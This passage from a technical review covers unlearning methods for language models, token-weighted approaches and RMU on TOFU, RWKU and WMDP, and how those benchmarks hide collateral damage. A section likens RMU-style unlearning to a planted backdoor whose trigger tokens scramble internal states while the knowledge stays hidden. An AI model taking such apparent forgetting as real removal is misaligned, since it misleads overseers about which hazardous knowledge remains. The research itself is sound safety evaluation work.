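Wan and colleagues' method, Selective Unlearning, uses two assistant models. One learns from all the data and the other only from the retain set. The method selects a token if their probabilities for it differ by more than a threshold $\gamma$:

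$$|p_{\text{all}}(y_i \mid c_i) - p_{\text{retain}}(y_i \mid c_i)| > \gamma$$

If the first assistant gives an invented author's birthplace a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.05, the difference is 0.85. Both might give the word "in" before it a probability of 0.95, so the difference for that word is zero. The comparison resembles the TOSS score for fine-tuning data, except that the two assistants differ in knowledge rather than safety. The method then applies the reversed loss to a window of five tokens around each selected token, to remove the whole phrase.

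The assistants can be language models or tables of how often words follow one another, which need only about 20 megabytes of memory. With the tables, the score on the retained news articles was 0.20, slightly better than 0.17, and forgetting was still almost complete. The method's main weakness is that it needs an assistant that lacks the knowledge, which is easy to arrange for invented authors. But if the knowledge came from pretraining, two assistants fine-tuned from the same pretrained model would both have it, and their predictions might hardly differ.

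In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) used an outside model to divide each forget text into unwanted words and general words. They asked ChatGPT-4o to mark the words that directly answer the question, leaving out the author's name unless the question asks for it. In three runs with the same instructions, the sets of marked words overlapped by 87% to 91%. For texts too long for ChatGPT, they hid one word at a time and counted it as general if a small model, DistilBERT, guessed it correctly.

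Their experiments also showed that leaving the general words out of the forget loss isn't enough to preserve a model's utility, which combines its performance on retained and real-world facts. They began with NPO, a gentler alternative to the reversed loss. When they applied it to every word of the text about 5% of the TOFU authors, a Llama 2 model's utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. When they applied it only to the unwanted words, utility still fell to 0.21. The model kept getting worse at predicting the general words, even though the loss excluded them, because changes made for one word affect the predictions of others.

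Zhou and colleagues therefore trained the model to keep predicting the general words in the forget texts, and also changed the forget loss. A model computes a raw score for every possible next word and converts the scores to probabilities, so it can make one word less probable by raising the scores of many others. The new loss lowers the unwanted word's own score instead. Utility rose to 0.67, with forgetting as good as before. The method's weakness is that it depends on an outside model to identify what is unwanted, and that model may have to process private or dangerous text to do so.

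Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, need no outside model. Their method, ETW (Entropy-guided Token Weighting), weights each token by how uncertain the model is at that position:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid c_i)\log p(v \mid c_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{nH_i}{H_1 + H_2 + \dots + H_n}$$

The entropy $H_i$ sums over every token $v$ in the model's vocabulary, and $n$ is now the number of tokens in one answer. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of one half. If the other half goes to one alternative, the entropy is 0.69. If it is spread evenly over 50 alternatives, the entropy is 2.65, and the token gets nearly four times the weight. Koh and colleagues reason that a name such as "Carmen" has many plausible alternatives, but a function word such as "the" has few.

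The weakness is that a model can be uncertain about a token that reveals nothing secret, such as one of several plausible adjectives, and certain of a secret it has memorised. Even so, ETW did well on one informative test. Before unlearning, a small Llama model gave the answer-bearing tokens for 10% of the authors an average probability of 0.957. A model that had never seen those authors gave those tokens 0.415, since it could partly guess the answers. ETW also brought the first model down to 0.415, while reversing the loss on every token left it at 0.578.

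Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, combine entropy with a form of attribution. Their method, TokenUnlearn, hides all the nouns in the question and measures how much the log-probability of each answer token changes. A large change suggests that the model was using the question's subject to recall a fact. The final score is:

$$\phi_i = 0.7\,\Delta_i + 0.3\,H_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the size of the change, and both $\Delta_i$ and $H_i$ are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The method applies the forget loss to the top-scoring 20% of tokens in each text. In tests on TOFU, selecting 10% left some of the knowledge in the model, and selecting 60% gave results close to those of unlearning every token. The fixed share is a weakness because texts differ in how many of their tokens need to be forgotten. In a 50-token answer with a single secret token, the method would also suppress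 nine harmless ones.

### Scoring one answer

One question in TOFU is what the parents of an invented author, Carmen Montenegro, do for a living. The answer includes her name and a remark that both parents "had respectable professions", but the only secret information in it is that her mother is a waitress and her father is an optometrist.

Koh and colleagues published a figure showing this answer scored under several rules. One marks every noun, much like FineHarm's rule for harmful sentences. It selects the two jobs but also words such as "parents", "mother" and "father", which reveal nothing. ETW instead emphasises "Wait" and "Opt", the first pieces of the two job titles. The remaining pieces get little weight because they are easy to predict after the first. This makes sense because a model that doesn't begin the word is unlikely to finish it.

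Yüce and colleagues appear to have scored the same answer, but they judged ETW less favorably. In their figure, ETW also gives weight to "respectable", "both" and "had", where the model was only unsure of the phrasing. The two teams may have used different settings. ETW has a temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the entropy calculation, and Koh and colleagues found that the best value depends on how many authors the model has to forget.

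### Using the retain set to find the tokens

Yüce and colleagues' own method, ATWU (Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning), starts from the reason for choosing tokens in the first place. Suppressing a structural token makes the model worse at the retain texts, and suppressing a secret one shouldn't. They turn this into a definition. The retain conflict of a token is the lowest possible cost of suppressing it while keeping the model good at the retain texts:

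$$\kappa_i = \min_{\theta}\left[\,R(\theta) - R^{*} + f_i(\theta) - f_{\min}\right]$$

$R^{*}$ is the lowest retain loss any parameter setting can achieve, and $f_{\min}$ is the lowest possible forget loss on a token. If some setting achieves both at once, the conflict is zero. A token is forget-specific if its conflict is small and structural if it is large. A model could replace "optometrist" in the answer above with another job without doing worse on the other authors, but to unlearn "was" it would have to become worse at ordinary sentences.

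Calculating this directly would mean training a separate model for every token in the forget set. Yüce and colleagues instead choose the tokens and the parameters together:

$$\min_{\theta,\,z} L(\theta, z), \qquad \text{with each } z_i \text{ equal to 0 or 1 and } z_1 + \dots + z_n = \rho n$$

The constant $\rho$ is the share of tokens to suppress. Fixing it rules out the trivial choices of suppressing nothing or everything.

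### The recovery theorem and its assumption

The theorem gives conditions under which solving this joint problem identifies the right tokens. Its separation assumption is that the forget set truly divides into forget-specific and structural tokens, and that there are two numbers, $\varepsilon \ge 0$ and $\delta > 0$, that bound the penalties for suppressing them. Suppressing all the forget-specific tokens together must carry a penalty of at most $\varepsilon$, and suppressing any single structural token must carry a penalty of at least $\varepsilon + \delta$. If $\rho$ is no larger than the true share of forget-specific tokens, every token in the best solution is forget-specific. If $\rho$ equals that share, the best solution contains exactly the forget-specific tokens.

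Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 2. A selection made up only of forget-specific tokens has a cost of at most 1. A selection with even one structural token has a cost of at least 3, because adding tokens to a selection never lowers its cost. The minimum-cost selection of the required size therefore can't contain a structural token.

The assumption is demanding because it compares the total penalty for suppressing a set of tokens with the penalty for suppressing just one. If each of 1,000 secret tokens carries a small penalty, and the penalties add up to 10, then every "the" and "was" in the forget set must carry a penalty above 10 by itself. A very flexible model creates the opposite problem, because it could in principle learn to avoid "was" in one sentence about Carmen Montenegro's father and use it normally everywhere else. Suppressing "was" in that sentence would then carry almost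 no penalty, so it would count as forget-specific. In practice, training tends to change similar sentences together, and the method relies on this.

The theorem also assumes that the split between tokens that are easy and hard to suppress matches the split between secret and harmless words. It shows that solving the joint problem identifies the tokens that are easy to suppress, but whether those are the tokens a developer wants to remove depends on the retain set. Yüce and colleagues acknowledge that a clean split may hold only approximately in natural language, and that a developer has to guess $\rho$.

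### A linear scorer

Storing a separate weight for every token would not help with new text, so ATWU calculates the weights from the model's internal states:

$$z_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s\cdot h_i}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the internal state at token $i$, $s$ is a single learned vector, and $s \cdot h_i$ is their dot product. A dot product of 2 gives a weight of 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. Since $s$ starts as all zeros, every token begins with a weight of 0.5. One penalty pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, and another keeps their average near $\rho$.

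Training alternates between the model and the scorer. The model takes several steps with the token weights fixed, then the scorer takes a step with the model fixed. The retain loss doesn't depend on the scorer, so it can influence the token weights only by changing the model. Training on the retain texts keeps the model's confidence in structural tokens high while its confidence in the secret ones falls, and the scorer can learn from this difference. An experiment by Yüce and colleagues supports this account. The scorer failed to find the secret words when the model had memorised every answer, but found most of them when the model had been trained only on the retained authors.

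ATWU also replaces the reversed loss with one that has a brake:

$$f_i = p_i^{\,\beta}\log p_i$$

The extra factor shrinks as the token becomes less probable. With $\beta = 2$, it is 0.81 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.01 at a probability of 0.1, so training has little effect on tokens the model has already unlearned. This loss is also bounded below, as the theorem requires. In the full method, the exponent is $\beta z_i$ instead of $\beta$, which the theorem doesn't cover.

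### Results on TOFU and RWKU

Yüce and colleagues tested forgetting by asking each question in several wordings, with and without related examples in the prompt, and having GPT-5.4 mini grade the answers. They counted the answer that revealed the most. In the table, "forgotten" is the percentage drop in this worst-case score, and "lost" is the percentage drop in the average score on facts the model was meant to keep. For TOFU, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters had to forget 20 authors. For RWKU, a smaller Phi-3 model had to forget 10 public figures.

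| Method | TOFU, forgotten | TOFU, lost | RWKU, forgotten | RWKU, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed loss on every token | 39.7% | 17.3% | 81.9% | 36.7% |
| Loss with brake on every token | 66.8% | 4.8% | 78.0% | 26.1% |
| SatImp | 78.6% | 3.0% | 77.3% | 29.3% |
| RMU | 87.2% | 1.3% | not tested | not tested |
| ATWU | 95.2% | 3.5% | 81.4% | 22.7% |

SatImp weights tokens by the model's confidence in them, and RMU disturbs the model's internal states on forget texts without choosing tokens. ATWU had the best net score on both benchmarks, measured as what a method made the model forget minus what was lost in the process. On TOFU its lead over RMU was modest, at 91.7 to 85.9. RMU had looked weak on TOFU in some earlier work, and Yüce and colleagues attribute the improvement to careful tuning. Small differences between methods in this field may therefore reflect how much effort went into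 tuning each one. The final results also come from single runs.

The RWKU results are less encouraging. Even with ATWU, the model's score on facts it was supposed to keep fell by more than a fifth. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, rose slightly, from 70.1% to 70.3%, so a general test can evidently miss a large loss of knowledge closely related to the target.

ATWU also needs enough forget text to train its scorer. When the Llama model had to forget only two TOFU authors, ATWU's net score was 50.0. A method that uses no token weights and trains the model to prefer a substitute answer scored 70.6.

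### What perfect labels would add

If choosing tokens is the main difficulty, giving a method the correct tokens should solve most of the problem. Yüce and colleagues tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, treating the tokens that ChatGPT marked for Zhou and colleagues as the correct ones. The table combines those results with others from the same model, which had to forget 20 authors.

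| Tokens to suppress | Forget loss | Forgotten | Lost | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Reversed | 37.8% | 13.0% | 24.8 |
| All | With brake | 50.0% | 8.5% | 41.5 |
| Correct ones | Reversed | 47.4% | 7.9% | 39.5 |
| Correct ones | With brake | 90.2% | 3.9% | 86.2 |
| Chosen by ATWU | Reversed | 31.0% | 3.8% | 27.2 |
| Chosen by ATWU | With brake | 61.9% | 3.4% | 58.5 |
| Chosen by ATWU | With brake, weight in exponent | 84.4% | 6.3% | 78.1 |

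Correct labels helped a great deal, but only with the right loss. With the reversed loss, they gave slightly worse results than the brake without labels. ATWU's weights also hardly helped with the reversed loss. Using them with the ordinary brake gave a score of 58.5, and putting the weight in the exponent added the remaining 20 points. Much of ATWU's advantage therefore comes from how it uses its weights, not only from which tokens it picks.

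Yüce and colleagues also measured directly how well each rule finds the marked words. They calculated the chance that a rule ranks a forget-specific token above a structural one from the same answer, so guessing scores 50%. ATWU averaged 75%. Entropy and the noun rule scored about 67% to 68%, as did a rule that gives more weight to tokens the model assigns low probability. Rules that use differences between two assistant models, as in Selective Unlearning, scored between 54% and 63%. A rule that gives more weight to high-probability tokens scored 33%.

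Better token rankings did not reliably lead to better unlearning. ATWU ranked tokens better than any other rule, but with the same braked loss, its weights achieved a net score of 58.5, slightly below SatImp's 60.7. Entropy ranked tokens better than Selective Unlearning with word tables did, yet their net scores were almost equal, at 39.4 and 39.7.

The reference marks come from a language model, so small differences in score are hard to interpret. Koh and colleagues used a different set of marks for the same benchmark, and entropy scored at least 72% on those. A rule that emphasises only "Opt" in "Optometrist" also loses credit for the rest of the word, though that choice may be reasonable. A scorer as simple as ATWU's seems able to exceed its 75%, because one trained directly on the ChatGPT marks learned to reproduce them accurately within about a fifth of one pass through the data.

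### From facts about people to dangerous knowledge

TOFU and RWKU suit these methods because a fact about a person often depends on a few distinctive words, such as a name, a date or a job. A model that can't produce those words can't reveal the fact, and the words seldom have another use in the same context. Technical knowledge, by contrast, consists largely of relations between things, and harmless texts describe many of the same things and relations.

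Suppose medicine is the forget domain and biology is part of the retain domain. A forget text on diabetes contains the sentence "Insulin makes muscle cells take up glucose." The word "glucose" completes both a medical fact and a biological one. If the retain set includes biology texts that describe this process, suppressing the word raises the retain loss, so ATWU would tend to treat it as structural and leave the medical knowledge in place. If the retain set contains only news and novels, suppressing "glucose" barely raises the retain loss, so ATWU would tend to suppress it, and the model could lose some biology knowledge that the retain loss doesn't measure. The separation assumption doesn't divide the tokens as the developer wants in either case, because the same token is both forget-specific and worth keeping.

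Another result from Yüce and colleagues raises a similar doubt. They applied a scorer trained on invented authors to sentences about real people, and it gave high scores to the name and sport of the swimmer Michael Phelps and to the names of Barack Obama's dogs. Yüce and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the scorer generalises. But the model was never meant to forget Phelps, so the scorer seems to have learned to recognise words that answer a question, whether or not the answer should be forgotten. Such a scorer might well select both the dangerous and the harmless facts on a page that mixes them.

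Wu and Zhou's theoretical argument has a similar gap. They prove that suppressing fewer tokens makes each training step more precise, but they assume that secret tokens change the model only in directions that remove the targeted knowledge, and that other tokens change it only in unrelated directions. That assumption fails for a word that serves both the targeted knowledge and unrelated knowledge.

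Yüce and colleagues tested ATWU only on facts about people. Zhou and colleagues warn that their method may fail on WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark behind the *Deep Ignorance* word list, because such knowledge lies in the distribution of many words rather than in a few identifiable ones. According to *ICCU* (2026), the knowledge WMDP tests overlaps substantially with ordinary pretraining text, whereas the knowledge TOFU tests has to be added by fine-tuning. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes WMDP as testing a capability, not memorised facts about people.

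Wu and Zhou tested TokenUnlearn on WMDP. They hid noun phrases in the passages themselves, since the forget texts aren't questions and answers. They compared four unlearning methods with and without token selection on two models. The table shows the results for NPO. Random guessing would score 25% on every test.

| Model | Tokens suppressed | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
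| Llama 2 | None | 64.1% | 46.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama 2 | All | 34.7% | 25.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 2 | Top 20% | 32.8% | 24.8% | 56.9% |
| Qwen 3 | None | 75.9% | 54.3% | 66.3% |
| Qwen 3 | All | 42.6% | 28.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen 3 | Top 20% | 40.8% | 25.4% | 61.6% |

Selecting tokens roughly halved the damage to Qwen's general knowledge and slightly improved forgetting. In all eight comparisons, the model with token selection scored lower on both hazardous subjects and higher on MMLU, though some of the differences were tiny. This is the best evidence that selecting tokens can help remove dangerous knowledge.

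The result is weaker evidence that the method finds the dangerous tokens. The main comparison is with suppressing every token, so some of the benefit may come simply from suppressing fewer. MMLU averages over dozens of subjects, and the RWKU results show that such an average can reveal little about neighbouring knowledge. Wu and Zhou also note that traces of the unlearned knowledge may remain, and they did not test how easily further training would restore it.

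Koh and colleagues' results on WMDP are less favourable to ETW. To compare methods fairly, they chose versions of a 3-billion-parameter model whose MMLU accuracy had all fallen from 45% to about 35%. Since guessing scores 25%, each version had lost about half of its measured general knowledge. ETW reduced accuracy on hazardous biology from 53.0% to 36.5%, while reversing the loss on every token reduced it to 39.8%. The two methods did equally well on hazardous cybersecurity. A rule that suppresses only named entities, such as people, places and organisations, matched ETW on biology and did slightly better on cybersecurity. Entropy's advantage in finding secrets about invented authors did not carry over to these subjects.

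Choosing tokens may not be the best way to limit the damage from unlearning. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* describes a method that redirects a model's internal states while the model runs, leaving its parameters unchanged. On a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%.

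## Unlearning on hazardous-knowledge benchmarks and what else it damages

Most tests of unlearning on dangerous knowledge use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which was also the source of the hazardous-biology and cybersecurity scores for the token-weighted methods. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released the questions along with forget texts and an unlearning method, RMU. They reported that RMU lowered a model's score on the hazardous questions and mostly preserved its general abilities, including in biology and computer science. Later work casts doubt on how well RMU preserves those abilities, at least for harmless knowledge close to the hazardous kind.

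### What WMDP measures

WMDP has 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that leads to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. They also removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls. They expect a model that does badly on these questions to lack the dangerous knowledge too. They don't claim that a model that does well has the dangerous knowledge, because it might know the answers but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

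A developer who uses WMDP for unlearning removes some knowledge that isn't dangerous in itself. Li and colleagues distinguish general science, which a model should keep, from the expert knowledge that WMDP tests and the dangerous knowledge beyond it. Removing the expert knowledge is meant to block access to the dangerous knowledge, but some expert knowledge has good uses. For example, the biology questions cover viral vectors, which are also used in gene therapy. The researchers acknowledge that unlearning in cybersecurity may harm defenders as much as attackers, and they suggest giving approved professionals a version that hasn't undergone unlearning.

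In the standard procedure, the forget set consists of papers and other documents on the hazardous subjects, and the retain set consists of Wikipedia articles on any subject. After unlearning, researchers test the model on WMDP, where guessing would score 25%, and on MMLU to see how much general knowledge is left. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still follows this procedure and uses RMU as a comparison.

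### How RMU works

RMU stands for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It works on the model's internal states at one layer instead of on its predictions. Training pushes the state at every token of a forget text towards the same random vector, and keeps the state at every token of a retain text close to what it was in the original model. Based on the formula in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), the loss for one forget token $i$ and one retain token $j$ is:

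$$L = \alpha_f\,\lVert h_i - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha_r\,\lVert h_j - h_j^{\text{orig}}\rVert^2$$

$h_i$ and $h_j$ are the internal states at the two tokens, and $h_j^{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's state at the retain token. The double bars give the length of a vector, so each term is a squared distance. The vector $u$ is a random vector of length 1, $c$ sets how far the target lies from the origin, and $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_r$ set the balance between forgetting and retaining.

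Suppose an internal state had only two numbers, $u$ were (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ were 10. The target $cu$ would be (6, 8), and a forget token with the state (1, 2) would be at a squared distance of $5^2 + 6^2 = 61$ from it. The target is the same for "catheter" as for "the", so a state that reaches it contains almost no information about the text for the later layers to use, and the model produces nonsense or guesses.

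But words like "the" also appear in the retain texts, where the second term keeps their states from changing. To keep both terms low, the model has to distinguish forget texts from retain texts. The easiest clue is probably a specialised word that the retain texts never contain. If the model relies on such words, it should need few forget texts to learn them, and it should also perform badly when they appear in harmless questions. Researchers have tested both predictions.

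### A small sample, or only its keywords

A method that removed facts one by one would need texts covering all of them. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, tested how few texts unlearning needs. They applied RMU and NPO, the gentler alternative to the reversed loss, to Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Before unlearning, Zephyr scored 64.7% on hazardous biology, 44.5% on hazardous cybersecurity and 58.5% on MMLU.

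| Method and subject | Hazardous questions, all forget texts | Hazardous questions, random 5% | MMLU, all forget texts | MMLU, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biology | 30.5% | 28.0% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| NPO, biology | 25.9% | 27.5% | 52.2% | 54.1% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 26.4% | 26.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| NPO, cybersecurity | 31.8% | 32.8% | 56.8% | 57.2% |

Unlearning with a random 5% of the texts worked about as well as using all of them. Three methods more elaborate than random selection, such as taking the texts the model had memorised best, made little difference. Smaller samples needed more passes, however. RMU normally goes through the full forget set once, while a 1% sample took more than 70 passes to do as well. Twenty passes through a 5% sample involve as much training as one pass through the full set, so a small sample reduces the amount of text needed but not necessarily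 the computing time.

Pal and colleagues then had a language model pick out the words in each sample most relevant to the hazardous subject. They kept only those words, in their original order, and trained on them for 300 passes. This produced most of the effect of the full sample.

This treatment might reduce the medical sentence "Insulin makes muscle cells take up glucose" to "insulin muscle glucose", which no longer states what insulin does. Training on such lists can hardly target particular facts and is more likely to teach the model to fail when those words appear. Pal and colleagues also suggest a less troubling explanation, which is that the forget texts overlap so much that a few can represent the rest. Both explanations could be true, and either would make WMDP an easier test than it appears.

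The forget texts also contain material that a developer might want to keep. For example, Pal and colleagues print a passage about the bacteria most often found in urine samples, which is routine medical knowledge. After unlearning with the full set, the 5% sample or the keywords, the model continued this passage with strings of symbols or a few words repeated over and over.

Unlearning from a small sample may be less durable. When the researchers fine-tuned NPO models on unrelated tasks, some of the hazardous knowledge returned. In some cases, such as fine-tuning on school mathematics, it returned faster in models that had unlearned from small samples.

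### Harmless questions that contain a forget word

Dang and colleagues tested the second prediction by replacing one wrong answer in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19. The term appears often in the WMDP forget texts. An out-of-place wrong answer should, if anything, make a question easier.

Compared with the original Zephyr model, accuracy fell by 19.0% with RMU and by an average of 23.3% across RMU and two of its variants. It fell by an average of 43.3% across six methods based on preference training, including versions of NPO. These figures must be relative to Zephyr's original accuracy, because a drop of 58.4 percentage points, the largest figure, would leave it far below chance. If Zephyr started at about 58%, its accuracy would be about 47% with RMU and 24% with the worst method. RMU lowers Zephyr's score on unaltered MMLU questions by only about one percentage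 point, so the inserted word seems to cause nearly all of the damage. The main test used a single, very common forget term, and a rarer one might do less harm.

Dang and colleagues compare unlearning to planting a backdoor in which the forget tokens trigger scrambled internal states. They conclude that the knowledge is hidden rather than erased. Consistent with this, moving RMU's random target further out made the model do worse on the altered questions.

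Their remedy is to add a little random noise to the internal states that the model has to match on retain texts, to make it less sensitive to small disturbances. The noise hardly changed scores on WMDP and ordinary MMLU. On the altered questions, it recovered more than 80% of the lost accuracy for the two variants of RMU, but only 34% for RMU itself. The theorem behind the remedy is weaker than the word "guarantee" suggests, because it puts the chance that the noise cancels the effect of a forget token at one half or less.

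*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how closely a method can depend on one word. The researchers had a small Llama model unlearn 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. The retain set covered other space missions, but the word "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set. They then asked the model ten harmless questions containing the word, about subjects such as a car model and the deepest part of the ocean.

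The table gives the results for six methods. GradDiff combines the reversed loss with an ordinary retain loss. PDU treats the retain loss as a constraint on unlearning. JensUn trains the model towards a short refusal, and JensUn++, the researchers' own method, trains it towards a full-sentence refusal. A disaster fact counts as revealed if the model gave it in response to at least one wording of the question.

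| Method | Answers to the ten harmless questions | Disaster facts revealed | Correct answers on other facts about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | 100% | 44% |
| RMU | Gibberish in all ten | 100% | 0% |
| GradDiff | Badly degraded | 16% | 0% |
| JensUn | Stray "No" in six | 12% | 0% |
| NPO | Mostly readable, but two mentioned the disaster | 96% | 16% |
| PDU | Fluent | 92% | 12% |
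| JensUn++ | Fluent | 4% | 0% |

When the researchers wrote "challenger" without the capital letter, the RMU model gave plausible answers again, though often wrong ones. It had evidently learned to react to the capitalized spelling, which is tokenized differently. Because of this dependence, it revealed only 4% of the facts when the questions named the shuttle, but 80% once the test also included questions that identified the disaster in other ways. RMU therefore disrupted harmless uses of the word and left most of the targeted knowledge in place.

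Fluent answers didn't prove that unlearning had worked either. PDU kept the model fluent but removed little of the target knowledge. JensUn++ removed nearly all of it, and the model still handled the word well, but it also refused every question about the shuttle's other history, such as the year of its first flight.

Better retain data largely fixed this for JensUn++. Peleg and colleagues trained the models again with a retain set that included the shuttle's other flights, unrelated uses of the word and questions phrased like the forget questions. The JensUn++ model answered 36% of the questions about the shuttle correctly, compared with 44% for the original model, and revealed none of the disaster facts. GradDiff's accuracy on all the harmless questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, close to the original model's 51.1%. The RMU model still revealed every disaster fact under at least one wording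 of the question.

Leaving out the unrelated uses of the word made little difference to JensUn++, perhaps because the questions about the shuttle's other flights already used that word. It may matter only that a forget word also appears somewhere in the retain set. That is easy to arrange for one shuttle, but for a whole branch of biology a developer would need harmless text covering thousands of specialised terms. Wikipedia articles chosen without regard to the subject are unlikely to provide it.

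### Whether the forget texts contain the answers

If unlearning lowers a WMDP score without removing the facts in the forget texts, the questions must depend on something else. To check how much the texts and questions have in common, *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) searched the forget texts for the longer words in each correct answer, ignoring very common ones. It found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions.

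A text can match a question without teaching its answer. Hu and colleagues read five of the cybersecurity matches and judged only one genuine. The others were coincidences, such as "address" meaning a memory location in the question and a network device's identifier in the text. They estimate that the forget texts teach the answers to 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. One fifth of the 46.1% that matched is about 9%, but a sample of five is too small to support a precise figure. Hu and colleagues didn't inspect the biology matches, which could also include many coincidences.

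The check helps to explain the results of Hu and colleagues' method, SHRED, which suppresses only the least predictable tokens in the forget texts. SHRED lowered cybersecurity accuracy by only 3 to 5 points, and more aggressive settings caused MMLU scores to collapse. Hu and colleagues conclude that WMDP tests ability in a whole domain and is outside SHRED's intended use. They had a motive to fault a benchmark on which their method did badly, but the results from small samples support their conclusion. A random 5% of the cybersecurity texts can't contain most of the answers, yet unlearning with RMU on such a sample brought accuracy down almost to chance.

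Unlearning may be working as intended when it affects questions that the forget texts never answered. Li and colleagues wanted a method that could remove a domain without access to every text about it, since no developer can collect them all. But the forget texts alone don't determine how far the model should generalise from them. If it generalises by vocabulary, it will also fail on safe questions that use the same terms.

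A model can also answer some WMDP questions without the knowledge they are supposed to test, for example because one option is more detailed than the others. Suppose a model could find the right answer from the options alone in a fifth of the questions and had to guess the rest. It would score $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.4$, or 40%, with no hazardous knowledge. To bring that model down to 25%, an unlearning method would have to destroy its harmless ability to compare answers.

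In *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered model scored about 50% on the published biology questions, 43% after the guessable ones were removed, and 36% with the answer options hidden. Its apparent advantage over guessing fell from 25 points to 18 and then 11. The change of format may explain some of the last drop, but a good part of an ordinary WMDP score seems to reflect skill at multiple-choice tests.

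### Safe questions next to the hazardous ones

MMLU is a poor check on nearby knowledge because few of its questions are near the forget domain. If a share $s$ of the questions are close to it, the change in the overall score is:

$$\Delta_{\text{MMLU}} = s\,\Delta_{\text{near}} + (1 - s)\,\Delta_{\text{rest}}$$

Suppose 2% of a benchmark's questions are close to the hazardous subject, and a model's accuracy on them falls by 50 percentage points while its accuracy on the rest stays the same. The overall score falls by one point, which a researcher could easily dismiss as a small side effect.

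In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) measured the nearby knowledge directly. Their benchmark, WMDP++, adds 100 safe questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity. They divided the hazardous questions into 25 topics per field, then had GPT-5.2 write four harmless questions on each topic at a similar technical level. The biology questions were meant to cover subjects such as the structure and evolution of organisms and the principles of diagnosis, without practical instructions.

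Five unlearning methods were tested on Zephyr and Llama 3. ELM trains a model to write about the hazardous subject as a novice would. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO. OrthoGrad removes the part of each unlearning step that would interfere with the retain texts. The table shows the biology results, and its fourth column covers only MMLU's school and college biology questions.

| Model and method | Hazardous biology | MMLU | MMLU biology | Safe nearby questions |
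|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, original | 65.9% | 58.7% | 72.0% | 98% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7% | 57.6% | 69.2% | 47% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6% | 52.8% | 46.3% | 28% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3% | 42.3% | 37.4% | 26% |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | 45.6% | 47.4% | 60.1% | 67% |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 52.7% | 57.7% | 36% |
| Llama 3, original | 69.1% | 60.1% | 74.7% | 100% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 25.0% | 40.2% | 37.9% | 26% |
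| Llama 3, ELM | 33.2% | 53.9% | 66.3% | 48% |
| Llama 3, NPO | 29.5% | 49.0% | 54.2% | 36% |
| Llama 3, SimNPO | 26.1% | 37.1% | 41.9% | 29% |
| Llama 3, OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 53.8% | 62.1% | 38% |

RMU on Zephyr is the clearest case of hidden damage. After unlearning, Zephyr's score fell by about one point on MMLU and three points on MMLU biology, but its accuracy on the safe nearby questions fell by 51 points. The biology subset revealed little more of the damage than the full benchmark, probably because its school and college questions seldom use the specialised vocabulary of the forget texts.

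The methods reduced Zephyr's performance on safe questions about related topics almost as much as on hazardous ones. RMU removed 84% of Zephyr's advantage over guessing on the hazardous questions and 70% on the safe ones. NPO removed 99% of it on both. SimNPO preserved more of Zephyr's safe knowledge than the other methods, but it also left about half of the advantage on the hazardous questions.

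Diamant and colleagues overstate their case when they describe MMLU scores as largely stable. MMLU fell by 6 points or more in most of these tests, and by about 20 for Llama 3 with RMU. The 20-point drop may reflect poor settings as much as RMU itself, because the researchers had to find their own settings for Llama 3, whereas for Zephyr they used the model that RMU's developers had published. MMLU can reveal severe damage, but a good score doesn't rule out heavy losses close to the forget domain.

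The safe questions have weaknesses too. The researchers relied on language models to judge the biology questions, because checking them would have taken too much of a human expert's time. An expert did check the cybersecurity questions, and the result was similar, with RMU lowering Zephyr's accuracy on them from 96% to 46% while MMLU again fell by about a point. Each field has only 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. Chance could explain small differences between methods, but not a fall of 50 points.

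Before unlearning, Zephyr answered 98% of the safe biology questions correctly but only 72% of the school and college ones, although the safe questions were supposed to be at expert level. The safe questions may be easy to answer from the options, like those that *Deep Ignorance* removed. If so, part of the drop after unlearning shows that the models lost the ability to compare options when the subject came up, rather than safe biological facts, though either loss would hurt users with harmless questions.

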